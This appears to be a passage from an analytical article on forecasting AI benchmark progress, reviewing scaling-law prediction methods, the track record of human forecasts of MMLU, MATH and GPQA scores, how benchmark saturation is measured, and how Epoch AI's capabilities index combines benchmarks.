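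In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods using 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the best scores in the next one. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating (based on people's votes between pairs of answers) or PC-1, a single number summarising a model's results on several benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error, an average that counts large misses more heavily.

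| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The release date was the better starting point in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in data and training. Even the best method was typically off by 8 points, and few models set records, so small differences in the table mean little. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that all six benchmarks had a ceiling of 100%. This assumption has little effect on forecasts for models with middling scores, but it would bias forecasts for models near the ceiling.

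Epoch AI's paper cites an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so the paper's 6-point error applies to a fairly distant forecast.

Loss has become a poor guide to the benchmark results of reasoning models in particular. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 such models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the order with their benchmark results. The rank correlation was 0.52 for MMLU-Pro and 0.25 for GPQA, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

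A much better method was to give each model a worked solution written by a stronger model and measure how well it predicted each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps. A weighted mix of such measures, tuned on four other benchmarks, reached correlations of 0.88 for MMLU-Pro and 0.87 for GPQA. In a separate test, similar measures roughly halved the error in predicting accuracy later in a training run, after up to 18 times as much compute.

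In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of many training runs. Given accuracy over the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves based on loss.

On MMLU, the logistic curves had an error of 3.6 points, little better than the 3.9 points from predicting the same average score every time. The neural network's error was 2.0 points, and 2.1 without loss figures as input, so nearly all its benefit on MMLU came from using the same model's earlier scores. The language models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the largest ones. The logistic curves' errors were also about four times as high for new model families as for new runs of families already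 in the data.

The hardest case for any of these methods is a test that small models fail completely, as they do on much of HLE. A row of scores near zero has no trend to extend. The remedy proposed by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed, and increase the share from nothing to the whole solution in steps of a tenth. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. One S-curve can therefore cover both:

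Accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the share of the solution shown, and σ is the logistic function. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and the β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Across GSM8K, HLE and AIME, a mathematics competition, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one GSM8K experiment, the researchers used models with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as many. That model scored 25.9%. A version of the method in which a stronger model influences the answers came within 3 points of that score, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. The main comparison is biased towards hints because van Adrichem and colleagues left out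 model families in which every member already scored above zero on the original test, where ordinary curves work best.

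## How accurate were the forecasts of MMLU scores?

Researchers have asked people to predict MMLU scores, sometimes for money. The first forecasts, from 2021, were far too low, but by 2023 the best were within a point of the eventual record.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had supervised Hendrycks, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each gave a probability distribution rather than a single number.

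The forecasters' central forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was 57.1%, but Chinchilla had already reached 67.5% that March. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), they had rated a score that high "incredibly unlikely". They expected 63.4% for June 2023, which Chinchilla passed 15 months early. They missed by even more on the competition problems in MATH, predicting 12.7% when the result was 50.3%. That score came from Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text that Google published just before the deadline.

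The forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every machine learning test. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video recognition test, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures. Older forecasts also show no clear bias towards caution. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

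The forecasters also had hardly any trend to extrapolate, because the best MMLU scores in August 2021 came from models released in 2020. AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Few other researchers had written down a prediction, so the comparison is mostly anecdotal.

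### The forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group. His median for June 2023 was 82%, with a 25% chance of a score below 77% and a 25% chance of one above 89%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was slightly higher than Steinhardt's.

GPT-4's score of 86.4% resolved the question. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that this was at the 66th percentile of his own distribution and far outside Hypermind's. He had warned Hypermind's forecasters in a post, four weeks before their contest closed, that their median was too low. Flan-PaLM passed 72.5% in October 2022.

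Steinhardt's written reasoning makes it possible to check more than the final number. He estimated that scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month and assumed they would now rise three quarters as fast, or 10.8 points in a year. He also asked what would happen if one model combined the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva. Chinchilla scored 54.9% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, and Minerva scored 75.0%. With 57 subjects in total, the combination would add

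(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and bring the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. Steinhardt thought it 65% likely that a laboratory would train such a model. Adding about five points for other improvements gave 79.2%, while adding the 10.8 points from the trend gave 85%.

He then allowed for the chance that no important new model would appear. Laboratories had published six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. This lowered his median slightly, to 82%.

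In 2023 Steinhardt judged this reasoning "fairly good". He had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 was a general model with no known special training for MMLU. He had also listed better chain-of-thought prompting and document retrieval as possible sources of improvement, but GPT-4 achieved its score without either. His conclusion that the gain came mainly from scale is plausible but can't be checked, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data.

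One error made Steinhardt's forecast more accurate. He added a year of trend to 74.2%, a score that no model had reached. The past trend already consisted of improvements like the one he expected from combining Chinchilla and Minerva, so he partly counted the same progress twice. Starting from the actual record of 67.5% would have given only 78.3%. His assumption that progress would slow, however, lowered the forecast. With no slowdown, the straight line from Chinchilla's score reaches 85.5% in June 2023, less than a percentage point below GPT-4's score. That line reaches 100% a year later, so he was right to expect a slowdown but expected it too early.

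Steinhardt's MATH forecast was slightly too high. His median was 73%, and the actual result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Both results were well inside his range, as they usually should be for a well-calibrated forecaster, but two results are too few to establish calibration, as he points out.

Later accounts sometimes fail to distinguish the two rounds of forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2021–2023 experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) systematically underestimated progress. The passage it quotes about results in the "far right tail" refers to the forecasts for June 2022. A year later, Steinhardt and the Metaculus users had largely corrected the error, but Hypermind's forecasters had not.

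### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts for MMLU scores were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 93% forecast especially interesting because it implied that a single model would match specialists on a wide range of written exams.

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* uses the highest score published by each June 30 in a paper or official announcement, excluding models trained specifically on MMLU data. By these rules, the record for June 2024 is at least 90.4%, the score Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The record for June 2025 is at least 93.3%, scored by o3. The table uses these scores as the outcomes.

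The last column shows the predicted share of wrong answers divided by the actual share. A value of 2 means the forecasters expected twice as many wrong answers as the best model gave. This ratio allows a fairer comparison across years, because forecast errors measured in percentage points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Target date | Median | Record | Error (points) | Predicted ÷ actual wrong answers |
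|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2021 | Hypermind | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | 1.3 |
| Aug–Sept 2021 | Hypermind | June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% | −23.0 | 2.7 |
| July 2022 | Hypermind | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | −13.9 | 2.0 |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% | −4.4 | 1.3 |
| July 2022 | Metaculus | June 2024 | 88% | 90.4% | −2.4 | 1.25 |
| Aug 2023 | Metaculus | June 2024 | 90.2% | 90.4% | −0.2 | 1.02 |
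| July 2022 | Metaculus | June 2025 | 93% | 93.3% | −0.3 | 1.04 |

The July 2022 forecast for June 2025 was off by only 0.3 points, but only because two errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected the record MMLU score to rise 11 points in two years, from about 82% in 2023 to 93% in 2025. They did not anticipate the jump to GPT-4, which put the 2023 record at 86.4%, and they overestimated the gain over the next two years, which was 6.9 points.

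A simple logistic curve through GPT-3's and Chinchilla's scores, with an upper limit of 100%, would have been about as accurate as the forecasts. It gives 83% for June 2023, 91% for June 2024 and 96% for June 2025. The 2023 figure is three points too low, and the 2025 figure is more than two points too high.

MMLU scores are hard to compare because developers use non-standard prompting, as Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) points out, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. If Metaculus had required one standard prompt, its August 2023 forecast might have been more than a point too high instead of almost exactly right.

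Forecasts from just before a question closes are poor evidence of foresight, though they can look even more impressive. The final median for June 2023 in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.61%, only 0.2 points above the result. GPT-4's score had been public since March, so forecasters only had to guess whether another model would beat it in time. The lower quartile was 85.59%, which was already impossible because a record can't fall, so some users had probably not updated their predictions.

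The last forecast in Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. In romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (2024), the last forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. As with MMLU, these last forecasts don't show what forecasters expected a year earlier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

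A larger comparison of experts and generalists comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

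Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to the actual AI results:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

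For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MMLU result was at about the experts' 75th percentile and the superforecasters' 93rd. The experts' forecast was therefore too low, but not badly so, as they gave a score that high about a 25% chance. The superforecasters gave it only about 7%, which is harder to put down to bad luck, especially as the other three results also surprised them.

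Steinhardt had reached a similar conclusion in August 2023, before the questions resolved. He used the Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the result because it drew on an extra year of data. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Since the Metaculus median was 90.2%, the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been about 90%. They had therefore given about a 5% chance to exceeding a score that models reached in 2024.

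Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. These groups were not independent, since at least one tournament participant quoted Steinhardt's account of the 2022 misses as a warning not to underestimate progress. The tournament ended in October, three months after Steinhardt published his forecast, so its participants had more time to learn about new models.

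Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across the tournament's resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't generally cautious about technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

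Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, but MMLU scores were changing quickly. A no-change forecast made in October 2022 would have predicted Flan-PaLM's 75.2% for 2024, about 15 points too low. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

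### Why were the early forecasts too low?

Hypermind's forecasters seem to have stayed too close to the current score. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was only five points above Chinchilla's score, although the record had been rising by about a point a month. The forecast was also below the 74.2% that Steinhardt expected from combining two existing models. One participant later guessed that Hypermind's display of current scores had drawn less informed forecasters towards them, which is consistent with the low median.

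Hypermind's interface made the forecasts worse by limiting how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part in the 2021 contest, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He estimated a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the 2022 result inside his 90% interval. The limit could explain why the forecasters seemed so sure, but not why their central estimate was ten points too low.

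The interface does not explain the miss on MATH either. Lifland thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict MATH performance in 2026, using software that accepted any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

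Low stakes may have contributed. The 2021 contest offered $5,000 in prizes per question across all four years, with larger payouts for the later dates, so less than $1,250 was available for the June 2022 MMLU forecasts. Some forecasts may also have been out of date. A reader asked Steinhardt whether the 2022 Hypermind figures included predictions left over from 2021, which would have lowered the median.

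A forecast's interval can be too narrow whether or not its median is too low. For 2024 MATH scores, Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median forecast, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a result above Steinhardt's 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above the experts'. The chance of exceeding a 95th percentile should be about 5%, so Steinhardt's range was closer to the right width. He attributes this to practice, since most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

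Many forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on training. Planned Obsolescence points out that both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. The article predicted that a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who expected so little spending would naturally expect slower benchmark progress too.

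Some of the uncertainty was about when companies would publish their results. One participant in both Hypermind and the tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The model that settled the June 2023 question may therefore have existed when others made their forecasts. If OpenAI had waited until July 2023 to release GPT-4, Hypermind's median forecast would have looked considerably more accurate.

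### Did forecasters allow for label errors?

There is little sign that the forecasters accounted for wrong answer keys. Steinhardt's published reasoning for MMLU covers past progress, new methods and how much effort laboratories would make, but not errors in the keys. The omission is understandable, since the first detailed complaints about MMLU's keys appeared in 2023 and MMLU-Redux in 2024. He used the human expert score of about 90% as his point of comparison, which is several points below the estimated ceiling of 95.2% to 96.4%.

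The accurate forecast of 93% for June 2025 was two points below the estimated ceiling, so it doesn't show that Metaculus users had allowed for the ceiling. A later median forecast, probably also for June 2025, was 94.6%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). That was 1.3 points above o3's score and implied about a fifth fewer wrong answers, but it was still slightly below the ceiling. Label errors might have made the last few points harder to gain, but so might the hardest error-free questions.

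Forecasters expected scores closer to perfect on GPQA Diamond. The Metaculus medians were 92.8% for 2025 and 98.1% for 2026. The first was about a point above the 91.7% that Vals AI measured for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A model scoring 98.1% would miss only about four of the 198 questions. If 16 questions are invalid, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, that model would have to match the answer key on at least 12 of them, even if it answered every valid question correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in October 2026, almost two points below the median for that year. The forecasters either believed that Diamond had few serious flaws or didn't take the flaws into account.

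Manifold's play-money market *Will a text model achieve 100% performance on the MMLU* gave a 28% chance of a perfect MMLU score by June 2028. About 200 MMLU questions have wrong answer keys, so a model would have to answer all of them incorrectly to score 100%. It could do that by memorising the keys, but greater knowledge would hardly help. The market had very little trading, so the forecast reflects only a few people's opinions, but it shows how easily a forecaster can treat 100% as the natural upper limit.

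Some of the largest overestimates were for benchmarks where scores were still far from any ceiling. The earliest Metaculus question about MMLU, isinlor's *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), appears alongside a forecast for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The median forecast for the best HLE score before 2026 was 59.6%, but the best models had only just passed 50% in April 2026. HLE's estimated ceiling is about 85%, so errors in its answer key can't explain most of the difference. Forecasters may have started to expect too much progress after years of being surprised by how fast it was.

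### The survey of forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest tested a different group on a different set of benchmarks. It asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score, including o3 where available | Median forecast | Result | Error |
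|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

These forecasters did much better than Hypermind's had in 2021, even though they expected large gains. Their errors still varied widely. Epoch AI's article calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it was closer to the original result of 66.3% than to the corrected 72.6%. On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

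The forecasts were clearly too high for only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score. Epoch AI doubts that flawed questions held scores to about 80%, though the result looks like what one would expect near a ceiling. Other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model had, so the best model still had room to improve. Some respondents had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to rise steeply, and they seem to have expected the final gains to come faster than they did.

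Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible average. The scores are not percentages, and the maximum average is about 1.82, which respondents could have worked out from the information supplied with the survey. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. A limit set by faulty answer keys is much harder to notice because it isn't stated alongside the question.

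## How is progress tracked once a benchmark is near its ceiling?

When the best models all score within a point or two of each other, a benchmark can no longer show which is best or how fast they are improving. Researchers can then switch to a harder benchmark, or combine many benchmarks into one scale on which scores can keep rising after any single benchmark reaches its ceiling.

### Measuring saturation

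*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and also close to the highest score the benchmark allows. People often use the term more loosely, for benchmarks where scores look high or pass a human baseline. Under the paper's definition, a benchmark whose top models are tied well below its limit has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. Slides presenting the study (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

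Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best scores with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. S is 1 for an exact tie and close to 0 for a clear separation. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The formula uses √n where the usual standard error uses n. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with n the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Whether MMLU counts as saturated depends on this choice. If the best model scores 93% and the fifth best 91%, using √n means counting the 14,079 test questions as about 119, which gives S = 0.72, or high saturation. With all 14,079, S would be practically zero. The smaller number is defensible, since a change of prompt can shift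 an MMLU score by several points.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n in the saturation index, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (of five). The order is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. The index also treats the best observed score as the limit, so a benchmark with five models tied at 40% would look as saturated as one with five tied at 95%. Some of the 29 may therefore have stagnated without reaching their ceiling.

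The study also compared benchmarks with different designs:

| Design feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
| Languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |
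| Who wrote the questions | Experts, crowd workers or programs | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but about 21 months older |

Four private benchmarks are too few to show that keeping questions private doesn't help prevent saturation. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. The age effect is modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. The size effect results partly from how the index is calculated. With 16 times as many questions and the same scores, an index of 0.72 would fall to 0.27.

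### Switching to a harder test

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually switch to a harder one, but scores from the two don't form a continuous trend. GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, so a chart that switched tests at that point would show a sharp drop even though the model hadn't changed. Adding 15 points to every later score wouldn't make the scores comparable, because the gap between the two tests shrinks as both scores approach 100%.

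Rates of progress can't be compared directly across benchmarks either. Scores rose almost three times as fast on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU-Pro, but this doesn't mean that models learned graduate science faster. Once models reach the level of a test whose questions are all about equally hard, their scores rise quickly, while the same improvement raises scores more slowly on a test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions.

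### Joining benchmarks into one index

To put such tests on a common scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI uses their method, with regular updates, for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability (its ECI score), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

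Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to put the tests on the same scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. The log-odds of 88% are about 2.0, and dividing by the slope puts X 20 points above the old test's difficulty. A score of 50% puts X level with the new test's difficulty, so the new test is 20 points harder. Model Y has taken only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above X. Y should therefore score about 95% on the old test, and it can be compared with models that took only that test.

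The slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many overlapping results. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch AI now estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. In its example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

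The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time is a result rather than an assumption.

A single score can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one into two similar halves would give it about double the weight without adding any information. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists 59 entries, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HLE but not MMLU-Pro.

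### Does the index allow for a ceiling below 100%?

The curve has no parameter for an upper limit, so a sufficiently able model should approach 100% on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below that. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by rescaling scores before it fits the curve. Random guessing becomes 0 and, where a benchmark has a known error rate, the highest possible score becomes 1. The only example in its documentation is the first version of FrontierMath, with error rates of 43% on the first three tiers and 40% on the fourth. Epoch AI doesn't say there whether it corrects for errors in MMLU, GPQA Diamond or HLE.

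This correction suits FrontierMath, where a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by luck, but it could overcorrect on a multiple-choice test. If Epoch AI applied its own estimate that 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, the maximum score would be 92%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% would then rescale to 106%, and the procedure would have to cap it at 99.9%.

Without correction, the index underestimates strong models. The table assumes a test with a difficulty of 140, a slope of 0.1 and a true ceiling of 95%, and it leaves out guessing.

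| True ability | Score on the test | Estimated ability if the ceiling is ignored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.5% | 148.2 | −1.8 |
| 160 | 83.7% | 156.3 | −3.7 |
| 170 | 90.5% | 162.5 | −7.5 |
| 180 | 93.3% | 166.3 | −13.7 |

A model with an ability of 170 would score 95.3% on a flawless test, but the ceiling lowers this to 90.5%. The log-odds of 90.5% are 2.25, which puts the model 22.5 points above the test's difficulty instead of 30. The ten-point difference in ability between the two strongest models shrinks to an estimated difference of less than four points. No model could get an ability estimate above 169.4 from this test.

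The bias in the real index should be much smaller, because each model's score draws on several tests, and tests near the ceiling count for less. Under Epoch AI's noise formula, a test on which a model is expected to score 95% gives only about a fifth as much information about its ability as a similar test on which it is expected to score 50%. The fit can also offset part of a ceiling's effect by treating the test as harder than it is, or by treating scores as rising less steeply with ability than they do.

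### The trend since 2023

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

These scores come from Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026. The ECI record has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. From September 2024 to April 2025, the MMLU record rose by one point and the ECI record by more than ten. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 ECI points a year raises accuracy from 50% to 80% in the first year and to 94% in the second, which helps explain why models approach the ceiling of a single test so quickly.

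In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend. This is only weak evidence of faster progress, because it is one model and adding new benchmarks to the index can shift every model's score.

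A high ECI score doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal ECI scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade on these tasks was 17 points lower.

### Has progress accelerated?

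Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a change in the pace of progress. When the pace suddenly doubled, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detection is only a reason to look more closely. In the real data, they found that abilities rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Epoch AI found a change at the same date on the ECI scale, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

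A more careful test followed in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a software task models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and another based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- a line with at most one bend, at a date chosen by the fit
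- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- five curves that keep getting steeper (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola)

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the curve's error over the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process.

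Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Newer training methods may have helped less on that test because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

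There is good evidence that scores began to rise faster in 2024. Unmodelled ceilings can't easily explain this, because they lower the estimates for the strongest models and would tend to hide an acceleration. It is much less clear whether the pace will keep increasing, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The three measures are also less independent than they appear. The current ECI includes METR's measure and most of the tests in the mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. Epoch AI also chose the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models after it knew when reasoning models had arrived.

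### Are short, easily graded tests finished?

An index like the ECI needs a steady supply of benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that the usual benchmark design no longer provides them. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can finish within several hours, and that experts do better than models. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these four features.

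Adding images is probably the easiest way to make a benchmark harder. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while people seem to need well under half an hour to complete the task. Longer tasks may also leave room for improvement, such as playing a series of card games in which a player should improve with practice, or writing a C compiler as good as those in common use. But length alone does not keep a benchmark hard for long. On GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of a very long text, Claude Mythos scored 80% when no earlier model had reached 40%.

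For work without a short correct answer, Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess people. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and law reviews or short-story contests could judge AI submissions in a similar way. Benchmarks can also include tasks beyond what any expert can do. A program can check solutions to some unsolved mathematics problems, and on a task such as making software run faster, scores can keep rising past the best human result.

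The case is convincing for GPQA but less convincing as a claim about all tests of this kind. HLE keeps most of the older design, and in April 2026 its best scores were still far below its estimated ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues also found open-ended benchmarks about as saturated as closed ones, so making answers harder to grade may not be enough to prevent saturation. Their sample contained only text benchmarks, so it provides no evidence on whether images help.

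Replacing short tests is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that running the model on the firm's current index costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task. At that rate, a test with as many tasks as MMLU would cost about $374,000 per model. A test with 198 tasks, as many as GPQA Diamond has, would cost about $5,300, but a score of 50% would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Expensive tests will therefore tend to have fewer tasks, which makes it harder to distinguish similar models. Human judges also disagree with one another, so a new panel could change the scores even if the models stayed the same.

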